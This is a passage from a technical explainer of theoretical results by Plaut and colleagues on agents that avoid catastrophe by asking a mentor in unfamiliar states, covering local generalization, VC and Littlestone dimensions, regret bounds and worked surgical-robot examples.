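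The number of sections in the worst case grows with the horizon, from 100,000 for a million steps to 100 million for 10 billion steps. If the number were fixed, an agent could eventually ask the mentor in every section. The theorem shows that a proof of safety has to assume a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. It doesn't predict that surgical robots will fail, because no real surgeon alternates between cutting and holding still 100,000 times as the distance to an artery increases.

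### Limits on the policies and on the states

The VC dimension is one of two common measures of how complicated a policy class is. For policies with two actions, it is the largest number of states on which the class contains every possible combination of actions. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because a rule that holds still below a threshold and cuts above it cannot cut at 5 mm and hold still at 8 mm. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval can contain the first and third of three states but not the second. The coin-toss policies have a VC dimension of f, because if we pick one state from each section, the class has a policy for every combination of actions on those states. Since f grows with the horizon, their VC dimension has no finite bound.

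The Littlestone dimension of a policy class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make if the learner does not randomize. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) calls this the "optimal mistake bound". The adversary picks the states one at a time, and the learner finds out the correct answer after each step. Some policy in the class must fit all the correct answers.

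For thresholds, this number is infinite. The adversary starts with the state 0.5. If the learner guesses "cut", the adversary declares that wrong, so the threshold must be higher, and continues with 0.75. If the learner then guesses "hold still", the adversary declares that wrong too and continues with 0.625. After 20 mistakes, the possible thresholds all lie within a millionth of each other, but there are still infinitely many of them.

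A finite class can have a Littlestone dimension much smaller than its size. A learner can take the action that most of the remaining policies prescribe, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With a class of a million policies, the learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, though avoiding every mistake may take 999,999 questions.

According to a classical result that Plaut and colleagues cite, sublinear regret is possible in ordinary online learning exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. This would exclude thresholds, even though they seem simple. But the adversary's trick requires hitting ever smaller stretches of the line. Assuming that the world is smooth prevents this. A distribution over the next state is σ-smooth if it gives no set of states more than 1/σ times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, a stretch that covers a millionth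 of the line has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the next state. Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) proved that in smooth worlds a finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret. Plaut and colleagues (2026) allow any fixed distribution as the baseline instead of the uniform one.

Smoothness can be a strong assumption for a physical robot. If a blade can be anywhere in a 100 mm range but moves at most 0.1 mm per step, its next position must lie within a stretch covering only 0.2 percent of that range. With a uniform baseline, σ is then at most 0.002, and the terms in the bounds that grow with 1/σ are at least 500 times as large as for uniform states. If the current position and action determine the next position exactly, the world is not smooth at all, and the proof needs a finite Littlestone dimension.

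These conditions are sufficient for the positive results but not always necessary. For states on a line, Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm that handles thresholds even when an adversary picks the states. Local generalization helps because the adversary can keep causing mistakes only by picking states closer and closer to the threshold, where each mistake does less harm. They leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against an adversary.

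### Simple policies with fatal exceptions

Local generalization is necessary even when the policies and the states are limited. In their Theorem E.2, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is a single interval, so the VC dimension is 2, and that the states are independent and uniform, which is as smooth as possible. Even then, without local generalization, every agent that asks a sublinear number of questions has unbounded worst-case regret.

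The proof again divides the line into sections. The mentor takes action 1 in one randomly chosen section and action 0 everywhere else, and deviating from her policy is immediately fatal. Suppose the run lasts a million steps, the agent asks 10,000 questions, and there are 100,000 sections. The chance that the agent asks a question in the special section is at most 10 percent, but the run visits that section about ten times on average. An agent that takes action 0 wherever it has not asked dies on its first visit to the special section. If it ever tries action 1 in a section where it hasn't asked, it is almost certainly in the wrong section and dies there. Either way, its chance of surviving is about 10 percent. With 10 billion steps, a million questions and 100 million sections, that chance falls to about 1 percent.

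This problem would be easy in ordinary online learning, since a learner that knew the sections could take action 0 until the first correction and make only one mistake in total. The theorem does not rule out remedies other than local generalization. Plaut and colleagues conclude that without local generalization some other assumption is needed, and mention reasoning from a prior as a possible alternative.

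### The edge of a cliff

Local generalization seems to fail where safety matters most. Suppose a robot walks toward a cliff in steps of exactly half a metre, and the state is its distance from the edge. Another step is safe at 0.51 metres but fatal at 0.49. A mentor who goes as far as she can would step at 0.51 and stop at 0.49. If the robot is at 0.49 and copies the step she took at 0.51, its chance of survival drops from 1 to 0 over a difference of 2 centimetres, so L would have to be at least 50 per metre. The closer the two states are to the half-metre mark, the larger L would have to be, so no finite value is enough.

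If the robot's steps vary in length, the risk changes gradually, and L is finite. Suppose the chance of falling rises from 0 to 1 over 10 centimetres, which makes L 10 per metre. To guarantee that a copied answer loses at most 0.001, the robot could copy only from states within a tenth of a millimetre, so the assumption would be true but not very useful.

A cautious mentor helps more. If she always stops 2 metres from the edge, the robot can safely confuse states near the 2-metre mark, because both stepping and stopping are harmless there. A copied step is fatal only within half a metre of the edge, which is at least 1.5 metres from any state where she would take one, so an L of 0.67 per metre is enough even though the cliff is as sharp as before. But some tasks don't allow such a margin, such as removing a tumour that touches an artery, where the surgeon has to cut close to the artery.

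Plaut and colleagues answer this kind of objection with the X-ray example. If the risk jumps for spots larger than 3 mm, a suitable encoding would place a 3 mm spot far from a 3.1 mm one instead of treating size as a single number. For the cliff, one could add a number to the state that is 1 if there is ground under the next step and 0 otherwise. The states at 0.51 and 0.49 metres would then be at least 1 apart, and L = 1 would be enough.

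Under this reply, the assumption excludes nothing, because a suitable encoding always exists. With two actions, one can add to the encoding a number that is 1 where the mentor takes the first action and 0 where she takes the second. If she acts the same way in two states, using her action from one in the other loses no payoff. States in which she acts differently are at least 1 apart, and payoffs never differ by more than 1. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 1 in every world and for every mentor, including the world with the fatal interval.

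The positive theorems, however, need more than the existence of an encoding. The agent does not have to know L or construct the encoding, but it must be able to calculate how far its state is from the relevant states where it has asked the mentor. With the encoding that contains the mentor's action, these distances would reveal her answer in states where the agent had never asked, so it would hardly need her. A real agent has no such measure of distance unless somebody supplies it. The substantive assumption is therefore that the agent already measures distance in a way that separates safe states from dangerous ones. In the cliff example, its measure must put the two sides of the half-metre mark far apart before it has seen anyone fall.

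Plaut and colleagues point out that Lipschitz continuity raises the same questions about encoding. But in ordinary learning, the learner can notice and correct the errors that a poor encoding causes, while an agent that never sees its payoffs and cannot undo its mistakes may not be able to. They argue that detecting unfamiliar states, though "far from trivial", is easier than constructing a full encoding. They write that it is an open question whether existing detection methods measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization.

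## How an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking less often

An agent can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, given a suitable measure of distance and a simple enough policy class. Plaut and colleagues proved this in 2024 with an algorithm that combines an ordinary online learner, which keeps wrong choices rare, with a rule for asking in unfamiliar states, which limits the harm from each wrong choice. In the 2026 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the proof to any learner that makes few enough errors.

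### The chance of surviving the whole run

The agent's chance of getting through the run is the product of its payoffs, each of which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one step if none has happened yet. The agent tries to bring this product close to the one it would get by taking the mentor's action in every state it visits. Regret here is the expected difference between the logarithms:

regret = expected value of [log(product with the mentor's actions) − log(product with the agent's actions)]

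If the regret is 0.02, the agent's chance of survival is about 98 percent of the chance the mentor's actions would give. If the regret is 5, it is about 0.7 percent of that chance. Both chances are products over the states the agent visits, whereas the regret for reward compares two separate runs.

The logarithm keeps the comparison meaningful when even the mentor is likely to fail eventually. A mentor who gets through each step with probability 99.9 percent has about a 0.0045 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. An agent with 99.8 percent per step has a chance of about two in a billion. The difference between these survival probabilities is tiny, and would be however reckless the agent was, but the difference between their logarithms is about 10.

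Sublinear regret is far too weak a goal for this problem. A total regret of √T would be good in ordinary online learning, but for T = 10,000 it is 100, and the agent's chance of survival would be e^(−100) times the mentor's. Even a total regret of 0.5 for every T would leave the agent with only 61 percent of the mentor's chance. Total regret therefore has to be subconstant, meaning that it tends to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on the geometric mean of payoffs, which makes the average chance of catastrophe per step tend to zero but not the total chance.

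A run of a million steps can have a smaller total regret than a run of 10,000 steps if the agent in the longer run is more careful from its first step. The designer achieves this by choosing the agent's settings to suit T. Within a single run, the total can never fall if the mentor is optimal, because no step can have negative regret.

The agent never sees its payoffs, and it could hardly estimate them from experience, because it can have only one catastrophe. It would need several, over tens of thousands of trials, to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 2 in 10,000.

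### What the agent does at each step

The algorithm contains a default learner, which proposes an action in each state and improves when it sees the mentor's answers. The agent also keeps a list of the states where it asked because they were unfamiliar, together with the mentor's answers. The designer chooses a distance ε and a number k, the expected number of random queries. At each step, the agent does the following:

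1. It observes the state.
2. With probability k/T, it marks the step for a random query.
3. It gets a proposed action from the learner, which has not seen the mentor's answer for this step.
4. It searches its list for the nearest state in which the mentor's answer was the proposed action.
5. If that state is more than ε away, or if there is no such state, the agent asks the mentor, takes her action, and adds the state and her answer to the list.
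6. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. If the step is marked, it also asks the mentor.
7. If the step is marked, it shows her answer to the learner.

As an example, suppose the states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the surgeon holds still below 0.5 and cuts from 0.5 upwards. The run has 10,000 steps, ε is 0.01 and k is 1,000, so the agent marks one step in ten. A simple learner is enough here. It guesses that the surgeon's switch lies halfway between the highest state where it has seen her hold still and the lowest where it has seen her cut, with 0 and 1 as the initial limits. The run might begin like this:

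| Step | State | Marked | Learner's guess | Proposal | Nearest matching state on the list | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | no | 0.5 | cut | none | asks, then cuts |
| 2 | 0.300 | no | 0.5 | hold still | none | asks, then holds still |
| 3 | 0.625 | no | 0.5 | cut | 0.620 | cuts without asking |
| 4 | 0.710 | yes | 0.5 | cut | 0.620 | asks, then cuts |
| 5 | 0.450 | no | 0.355 | cut | 0.620 | asks, then holds still |
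| 6 | 0.452 | no | 0.355 | cut | 0.620 | asks, then holds still |

After step 4, the learner has seen one answer, "cut" at 0.71, so its guess moves to 0.355. This is worse than its lucky initial guess, and at step 5 it wrongly proposes cutting. The nearest state where the surgeon cut is 0.17 away, so the agent asks and holds still. At step 6, the agent's list includes a state only 0.002 away, but the surgeon held still there, which doesn't support cutting, so the agent asks again.

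The learner makes the same error twice because the agent did not mark step 5 and so did not show it the answer. The proof requires the learner to see a random sample of all the answers, and the agent's queries about unfamiliar states are not random. The agent also leaves its random queries off the list. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues explain that the bounds hold without them and that adding them would complicate the analysis.

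At a marked step in a familiar state, the agent takes its own action regardless of the mentor's answer, whereas the 2024 algorithm first switches to a policy that fits her answer. The 2026 proof would still hold if the agent took the mentor's action at these steps, since that could only remove errors.

### Learning from one answer in ten

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after every step. The mentor's policy is in the known policy class and always matches her answers, so the learner's regret is just its expected number of wrong proposals. Let R(T) be an upper bound on that number over T steps. The first of the three reductions in the 2026 paper turns such a learner into one that sees each answer only with probability k/T. Theorem 1 bounds its expected number of wrong proposals over the whole run:

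wrong proposals ≤ (T/k) × R(k)

The learner remembers only the marked steps, so its run is in effect about k steps long, and it makes at most about R(k) wrong proposals at those steps. The agent marks steps at random, regardless of the state or the proposal, so wrong proposals are as common at unmarked steps as at marked ones. There are T/k times as many steps in total as marked steps, so the learner makes at most about (T/k)·R(k) wrong proposals over the whole run.

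The number of marked steps varies from run to run, so the proof assumes that R is concave, meaning that each additional step adds no more to the bound than the one before. Runs with more than k marked steps then cannot raise the average above R(k). Plaut and colleagues also prove that the marked states are as smooth as the full sequence, since otherwise the learner's guarantee might not apply to them.

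In the example, a learner that has seen m answers guesses a switch that is off by about 1/(2m) on average. Its next proposal is wrong only if the state falls between the guessed switch and the true one. Adding up the exact probabilities gives about 3 wrong proposals over 1,000 answers, so the learner makes about 30 over the 10,000 steps. If it saw every answer, it would make about 4.

For general policy classes, the 2026 paper uses a learner with a finite list of N policies, each starting with a weight of 1/N. The learner proposes each action with a probability equal to the share of the total weight on policies that prescribe it. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every policy that was wrong by 1/e, about 0.37.

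If the learner has a probability q of being wrong at some step, the policies that are wrong hold a share q of the weight. The total weight is then multiplied by 1 − 0.63q, which is at most e^(−0.63q). If the mentor's policy is on the list, it is never wrong and keeps its weight of 1/N, so the total cannot fall below 1/N. The error probabilities over the whole run therefore add up to at most ln(N)/0.63. For a million policies, the expected number of errors is at most about 22, however long the run.

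The learner cannot list every policy in an infinite class, so it uses a finite list that contains a close match for each one. For a class of VC dimension d, a list of (41T)^d policies is enough. When a policy makes an error, the learner reduces that policy's weight instead of discarding it, because even the close match to the mentor's policy eventually makes an error. In a smooth world, the expected number of errors is on the order of d log T + 1/σ. If the class instead has finite Littlestone dimension, another learner makes at most as many errors as that dimension, even against an adversary.

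Learning from sampled answers is an older idea. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a similar result for a single algorithm in 2005. The 2024 paper relied on *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), by Russo and colleagues, whose regret bound is proportional to (T/k)² instead of T/k. In the example, that factor would be 100 instead of 10. However, their bound holds even if no policy matches all the answers.

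Their algorithm also keeps to a strict limit on queries, whereas k here is only an average. It aims for about √(T log(T)/2) fewer queries than the limit allows, so that chance fluctuations rarely bring it to the limit. For a limit of 1,000 random queries in 10,000 steps, the agent would aim for just under 800.

Missing answers may increase regret less in practice than these bounds suggest. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) reports simulations of 50,000 rounds in which a learner that saw only some of the answers had slightly more regret than one that saw them all. However, that learner adjusted how often it asked over time, and the agent here does not.

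### Why wrong proposals do little harm

Thirty wrong proposals could still mean thirty deaths. The second reduction uses the list of unfamiliar states to limit the harm. If the proposal is right, the agent takes the mentor's action whether it asks or not. If the proposal is wrong and the state is unfamiliar, the agent asks and again takes the mentor's action. It can lose something only if the proposal is wrong and the state counts as familiar. In that case, the list contains a state within ε where the mentor took the proposed action. By local generalization, using her action from that state costs at most L × ε. So:

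total loss ≤ (expected number of wrong proposals) × L × ε

This is the safety half of Theorem 5. The loss is a sum of differences in survival probability, which Plaut and colleagues interpret as the total irreversible damage. Dividing the bound by the smallest possible payoff gives a bound on the regret in logarithms. If every action has a survival probability of at least 0.9, this raises the bound by at most a ninth.

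In the example, the bound is 30 × 0.01 × L, or 0.3L. Suppose that later in the run the learner's guess is 0.494, the state is 0.497, and the list contains a "cut" at 0.503. The learner wrongly proposes cutting, and the agent cuts without asking because the listed state is only 0.006 away. This lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.006L. If L is 0.1, that is 6 in 10,000.

The agent cannot make this mistake much farther from the switch. The surgeon never cuts below 0.5, so every "cut" on the list is at 0.5 or higher, and the agent can wrongly cut only between 0.49 and 0.5. Likewise, it can wrongly hold still only between 0.5 and 0.51. Everywhere else, if a proposal is wrong, the agent asks.

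The bound of 0.3L is also pessimistic, because only about 18 of the 30 wrong proposals fall within 0.01 of the switch. If the risk of the wrong action rises steadily from zero at the switch, with slope L, the expected total loss is at most about 0.05L. With an L of 0.1, the agent would keep about 99.5 percent of the mentor's chance of survival.

The learner's guarantee applies even though the agent's actions affect which states come next and often differ from the learner's proposals. This is because the guarantee holds against an adversary who picks each state after seeing the learner's earlier proposals. Plaut and colleagues treat everything outside the learner as such an adversary, including the world, the mentor and the rule for asking. The real actions depend only on the states, the proposals, the random marks and the mentor's policy, so this adversary is well defined, and it is as smooth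 as the original world.

Russo and colleagues stated their result only for an adversary who fixes everything in advance. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that the result also holds for an adversary who reacts to the agent, because the decision to make a random query does not depend on earlier events.

The agent never sees the payoffs, so they cannot influence its behavior. One could run the agent for 10,000 steps and choose the risks afterwards, and the bound would hold for every choice that satisfies local generalization. The agent therefore does not need to know in advance which kind of harm to avoid.

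### Why the number of questions stays limited

An agent that asks whenever it is unsure might never stop asking. Plaut and colleagues point out that this can't be ruled out by counting how many states more than ε apart fit into a bounded space, because the agent can ask about states closer together than that. A listed state counts only if the mentor's answer there matches the agent's current proposal, so the agent may ask again near a state already on its list. In the example, it asked at 0.450 in step 5 and again at 0.452 in step 6.

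The proof therefore counts questions about unfamiliar states separately for right and wrong proposals. If the proposal was wrong, as at steps 5 and 6, the first reduction's limit on wrong proposals already covers the question.

If the learner correctly proposes the same action, say "cut", at two unfamiliar states, the earlier state is already on the list with the answer "cut" when the agent reaches the later one. If the two states were within ε of each other, the agent would have found the earlier one, and unfamiliarity would not have made it ask again. So for each action, these states must be more than ε apart, which makes them what mathematicians call a packing.

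In n dimensions, the number of points that fit more than ε apart grows as (diameter/ε)^n, where the diameter is the largest distance between any two states that the agent visits. Adding the random queries gives the other half of Theorem 5:

expected questions ≤ k + (expected wrong proposals) + C × (number of actions) × (diameter/ε)^n

Here C depends only on the number of dimensions n, and the formula leaves out a small constant for each action. If the diameter varies between runs, the formula uses the average of its nth power.

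In the example, at most 50 states more than 0.01 apart fit on each side of the switch, so there are at most 100 questions of this kind. Adding 1,000 random queries and at most 30 questions after wrong proposals brings the average total to at most about 1,130 questions, or 11 percent of the agent's steps. Most of these questions train the learner.

The learner also reduces the number of other questions. If the agent chose each proposal by coin toss, about half would be wrong. A wrong proposal always leads to a question when the state is more than 0.01 from the switch, and about 9,800 of the 10,000 states are that far away. The agent would ask about 4,900 questions because of wrong proposals alone, and this number would grow in proportion to T.

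### Choosing k and ε

A larger k means more random queries but fewer wrong proposals. A smaller ε makes each wrong proposal cheaper but makes more states unfamiliar. With n numbers per state, Plaut and colleagues choose:

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

For one dimension and T = 10,000, this gives the values in the example. Theorem 6 states that, in a smooth world with a policy class of finite VC dimension d, the total loss and the expected number of questions are at most of the order of:

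total loss: L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + expected value of diameter^n)

If an adversary picks the states, d is the Littlestone dimension and the 1/σ terms disappear. As before, dividing the first bound by the smallest possible payoff gives the bound on regret measured in logarithms.

The exponents follow from Theorems 1 and 5. Since T/k is T^(1/(2n+2)), the number of wrong proposals grows at that rate, apart from the logarithm. Multiplying this rate by ε, which is T^(−2/(2n+2)), gives T^(−1/(2n+2)), which tends to zero. The packing allows on the order of T^(n/(n+1)) questions, fewer than the k random queries.

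In the example, extending the run to a million steps changes ε to 0.001 and k to about 31,600. The expected number of wrong proposals rises from 30 to about 150, but the maximum loss from each is a tenth as large, so the bound on the total loss falls from 0.3L to 0.15L. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls from 11 to 3.3 percent.

The proof depends on a learner whose errors grow only logarithmically. A more typical bound in online learning is √T. With R(k) = √k, there could be T/√k wrong proposals, which is at least √T, so ε would have to shrink faster than 1/√T to bring the total loss to zero. In two or more dimensions, more than T states could then fit ε apart, and the bound on questions would be useless. This is why it matters that the mentor's policy belongs to the known class.

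The settings in Theorem 6 lead to fewer questions but a larger loss than in the 2024 paper. In one dimension and ignoring logarithms, the bound on questions grows as T^(3/4) instead of T^(5/6), and the bound on the loss shrinks as T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/3).

Theorem 5 allows a better choice of ε than Theorem 6 uses. In one dimension, with Theorem 6's ε, the packing allows only about T^(1/2) questions, compared with T^(3/4) random queries, so the agent can treat more states as unfamiliar. With ε = T^(−3/4), or 0.001 in the example, the packing would allow 1,000 questions instead of 100. The total would rise from about 1,130 to 2,030, but the bound on the loss would fall from 0.3L to 0.03L. For longer runs, the number of questions would still grow as T^(3/4), and the loss would shrink as T^(−1/2).

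These theorems cover agents with only two actions. For a robot that can cut, clip, hold still or withdraw, one can run four copies of the learner, each predicting whether the mentor would take a particular action. If every copy is right, exactly one predicts "yes", and its action is the one the mentor would take. With this method, the bounds on questions and on loss grow at most in proportion to the number of actions.

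Both settings depend on T, so the designer must know the run's length in advance. Plaut and colleagues write that planning for stretches of doubling length removes this requirement. Doubling works for the number of questions, but it cannot make the total regret tend to zero. An agent that does not know T starts every run the same way, however long the run turns out to be. If it risks anything in its first 1,000 steps, that risk remains part of the total, and the agent cannot make up for it later because it cannot do better than an optimal mentor.

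Doubling keeps the total bounded. In one dimension, Theorem 6's bound for each stretch is about 0.84 times the bound for the one before, ignoring logarithms, so the total over all stretches is at most about six times the bound for the first. The designer can make that total as small as desired by making the first stretch long enough, but the agent asks many questions during that stretch.

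## How avoiding catastrophe leads to high reward

The agent described so far avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor, but its algorithm isn't designed to seek reward. Plaut and colleagues nevertheless prove that any algorithm that meets their standard for avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. A self-driving car that never moves, which they call "hardly a vehicle at all", avoids crashes but doesn't meet this standard.

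### Why the parked car fails

The standard is demanding because the agent never sees its payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are. That behavior must meet the catastrophe bound for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, even one that changes from step to step.

The parked car does well if collisions are the only danger. But under another admissible function, standing still is fatal even far from any obstacle, as it might be on a railway crossing. The parked car would then fail, while a mentor who keeps driving would survive.

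For any mentor, one can write down the admissible function that is hardest on the agent. The mentor's own action always has a payoff of 1. Any other action has a payoff of

1 − L × (distance to the nearest state in which the mentor would take that action)

or 0 if this number is negative. Local generalization allows no harsher penalty. Suppose L is 0.1 per metre and the mentor stops only within 5 metres of an obstacle. A car that stands still 8 metres from the nearest obstacle has a payoff of 0.7, and at 15 metres or more its payoff is 0. If the mentor never takes some action anywhere, such as reversing on a motorway, local generalization doesn't limit the penalty at all, and the payoff can be 0 everywhere.

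In the worst case, catastrophe regret measures how badly the agent imitates the mentor. It grows whenever the agent takes an action that the mentor would take only in a distant state. To keep the total near zero, the agent must almost always do what the mentor would do in the current state or a nearby one. The parked car doesn't meet this requirement, because it departs from the mentor's behavior at nearly every step.

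According to Plaut and colleagues, an algorithm that is safe under every admissible payoff function must have other good properties, and these lead to high reward. Safety under just one payoff function is not enough, because two safe policies can earn very different amounts.

### Splitting the regret

Close imitation does not by itself guarantee a similar reward, since one small departure can take the agent somewhere the mentor would never have gone. Regret in an MDP counts this loss, because the mentor and the agent each move through states of their own:

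regret = (expected total reward of the mentor's actions in the mentor's states) − (expected total reward of the agent's actions in the agent's states)

Catastrophe regret compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the states the agent visits, so it does not directly show whether the agent has ended up in worse states than the mentor would have.

To connect the two measures, Plaut and colleagues add and subtract one quantity, the expected reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states. The regret then splits into two parts:

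state-based regret = (mentor's actions in the mentor's states) − (mentor's actions in the agent's states)

action-based regret = (mentor's actions in the agent's states) − (agent's actions in the agent's states)

Suppose a surgeon earns 0.9 at each of 10,000 steps. Her robot does the same for nine steps, but at step 10 it makes a bad cut that severs an artery and earns only 0.1. After that, no action earns anything, not even one the surgeon would choose. The surgeon earns 9,000 in total and the robot earns 8.2. Her actions in the robot's states would have earned 9, all in the first ten steps. The action-based regret is therefore 0.8 and the state-based regret is 8,991, so nearly all the harm from an irreversible mistake like this one is state-based regret.

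Most regret proofs for MDPs use value functions, which give the total reward that will follow from each state or action. Both parts of this decomposition instead contain only immediate rewards, and long-term effects appear only through the states that each run reaches. Plaut and colleagues believe this decomposition is new.

### Treating reward as safety

If R is an upper bound on the catastrophe regret for every admissible payoff function, then the action-based regret is also at most R. The payoff function was introduced as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the proof requires only that its values lie between 0 and 1 and that it satisfy local generalization. A reward function with these properties can therefore be used as the payoff function, and the catastrophe regret is then exactly the action-based regret.

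Bounding the state-based regret requires bounding how far the agent's states drift from the mentor's. At a given step, the mentor and the agent, in their separate runs, each have some probability of being in a particular region of states, such as "blade within 5 millimetres of the artery". The gap at that step is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all regions.

A small gap means a small difference in reward. For example, if no region is more than 3 percentage points more likely in the mentor's run than in the agent's, the expected reward of the mentor's actions differs between the two runs by at most 0.03 at that step. This is because, for any number h between 0 and 1, the states where her action earns more than h form a region, so the chance of being there differs by at most 0.03. The expected reward is the average of these chances over all values of h, so it also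 differs by at most 0.03.

At the start, the gap is zero. Plaut and colleagues compare both runs with a hypothetical step in which the mentor takes over from the agent's current state. For any region, the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of being there at the next step is the sum of:

(her chance of entering it from her states) − (her chance of entering it from the agent's states)

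(her chance of entering it from the agent's states) − (the agent's chance of entering it from the agent's states)

The upper difference is at most the current gap, because both chances come from the same policy and only the starting states differ. Therefore, only a new departure from the mentor's action can widen the gap, by at most the largest lower difference for any region. If the gap is 0.010 and the agent's next action changes the chance of entering any region by at most 0.001, the next gap is at most 0.011.

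To add up these departures, the proof uses the freedom to choose the payoff function. For each step, it picks a region and defines an action's payoff as the probability that the action leads into that region. "Catastrophe" here means landing outside the region, whether or not anything bad happens there. This payoff function is admissible if the transition probabilities satisfy local generalization. Its catastrophe regret, which is the sum of the lower differences for the chosen regions, is at most R. The same bound holds for every choice of regions, including the worst one at each step, so the gap never exceeds R.

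Because the agent cannot see which payoff function applies, its behavior cannot depend on it, and all the bounds hold for the same runs. If the agent could see the payoff function, it might meet each bound with different behavior, parking when only collisions mattered and driving when standing still was fatal, and the argument would fail.

With a gap of at most R at each of T steps, the state-based regret is at most T × R. Adding the action-based part gives:

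regret ≤ (T + 1) × R

Suppose R is 0.03 for runs of 10,000 steps and 0.015 for runs of a million. The regret is then at most about 300 in the shorter run (3 percent of the largest possible reward) and 15,000 in the longer one (1.5 percent). The regret grows with the length of the run, but its average per step falls. If R stayed at 0.03 for runs of any length, the average would not have to fall, which is why the total catastrophe regret has to tend to zero as runs get longer.

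A better proof could not remove the factor T. For example, an agent might choose the door to Hell with probability 0.03 and otherwise copy a mentor who goes to Heaven. Its catastrophe regret can be at most 0.03, all from the first step, but its regret in reward is 0.03 × (T − 1).

### The theorems and their assumptions

Plaut and colleagues state three versions of the result. In the table, R again bounds the catastrophe regret for all admissible payoff functions, and M bounds the expected number of steps at which the agent's action differs from the mentor's.

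| Theorem | Algorithm | Must rewards satisfy local generalization? | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | any with a bound R | yes | (T + 1) × R |
| 9 | any with bounds R and M | no | M + T × R |
| 10 | the 2026 algorithm | no | order of L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ) |

Theorem 9 allows the reward function to have jumps. For example, a hospital might give full marks for a cut at least 5 millimetres from the artery and none for a closer one. Since rewards are between 0 and 1, each wrong action loses at most 1 in immediate reward, so the action-based regret is at most M. The drift argument stays the same because it does not depend on the reward function being smooth.

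All three theorems assume a fully observed MDP in which each state is described by n numbers, and a mentor with a fixed, deterministic policy from a known class. The transition probabilities must also satisfy local generalization. Theorems 8 and 9 do not show how to find a suitable algorithm.

Theorem 10 uses the 2026 algorithm with the same k and ε as the catastrophe theorem. Like that theorem, it assumes two actions, a known T, a way to measure distances between states, and either finite VC dimension d in a smooth world or finite Littlestone dimension d, in which case there is no 1/σ term. The bound on the number of questions is also the same, including its dependence on the spread of the visited states.

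In one dimension, the bound on M grows as T^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms, while T × R grows as T^(3/4). For 10,000 steps these powers are 10 and 1,000, so almost all of the bound comes from possible drift. If ε were T^(−3/4), the whole regret bound would grow only as T^(1/2).

### Actions that must have nearly the same effects

Local generalization is a stricter condition on transitions than on danger. In any state s, an agent could take the mentor's action for s or her action for another state s′. For every region, the probabilities that these two actions lead there must differ by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

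Suppose the surgeon cuts at 5 millimetres or more from the artery and holds still when closer. The danger satisfies local generalization if cutting and holding still are about equally safe near 5 millimetres. The transitions satisfy it only if the two actions also lead to nearly the same next states, which they don't, because even a harmless cut changes the tissue. If cutting and holding still always lead to different states, then two states 0.002 millimetres apart, one on each side of the switch, require an L of at least 500 per millimetre. If the states on the two sides can be arbitrarily close, no finite L is enough.

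The assumption can still hold if the actions' effects become the same at the point where the mentor switches between them. Suppose a drain removes all the fluid above a mark, and the mentor opens it whenever the fluid is above that mark. Between steps the level also changes by a random amount, uniformly distributed over a range of 10 millimetres. At the mark, opening the drain has the same effect as leaving it shut. At 1 millimetre above the mark, opening it lowers the range of possible next levels by 1 millimetre, which changes the chance of landing in any region by at most 10 percentage points. An L of 0.1 per millimetre is therefore enough.

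Otherwise the encoding has to separate any states in which the mentor acts differently. If the actions have completely different effects, those states must be at least 1/L apart. Once ε is smaller than that distance, the agent never takes a wrong action, because every listed state close enough to count as familiar requires the same action as the current one. The regret is then zero, but most of the difficulty lies in finding such an encoding.

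In the 2025 version, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that local generalization may not hold if states represent only physical orientation, but they expect it to hold with a richer representation.

### Heaven or Hell with a mentor

The Heaven or Hell problem has three states and two actions, so there are only eight policies, and the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension. If the states are at least 1 apart, local generalization holds with L = 1. Theorem 10 therefore applies, even though the agent can never leave either destination.

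At the first step, the agent's list is empty, so the starting state is unfamiliar whatever action the learner proposes. The agent therefore asks for help, follows the mentor to Heaven, and has zero regret in both World A and World B.

The agent keeps making queries after it reaches Heaven because the 2026 algorithm does not use rewards or learn how its actions affect the world, so it cannot detect that its choices no longer matter. If one number describes each state and the run has 10,000 steps, the agent makes about 1,000 random queries, nearly all of them about choices that no longer matter.

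The agent can fail when a trap looks familiar. Suppose the right door leads to a second pair of doors with the destinations swapped, and the agent measures the distance between the two pairs as only 0.002. In a run of 10,000 steps, ε = 0.01, so if the learner proposes the same action again, the agent treats the second pair as familiar and walks into Hell. The theorem still holds. Because the same action leads to completely different places at the two pairs, L must be at least 500, which makes the bound on regret too loose to be useful for a run of this length. In a run of more than 250,000 steps, ε would be below 0.002, and the agent would ask for help.

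### As much reward as the mentor, and not much more

The regret bound only limits how much worse the agent does than the mentor, so if the mentor takes a path to Hell, the agent can follow her there and still have zero regret.

Under the conditions of Theorem 8, the agent also can't do much better than the mentor. If a reward function r satisfies local generalization, so does 1 − r. Applying the theorem to 1 − r shows that the agent's total reward exceeds the mentor's by at most (T + 1) × R. Theorem 10 has no condition on the rewards, so the same argument applies. The agent's average reward must therefore approach the mentor's even if a better policy exists.

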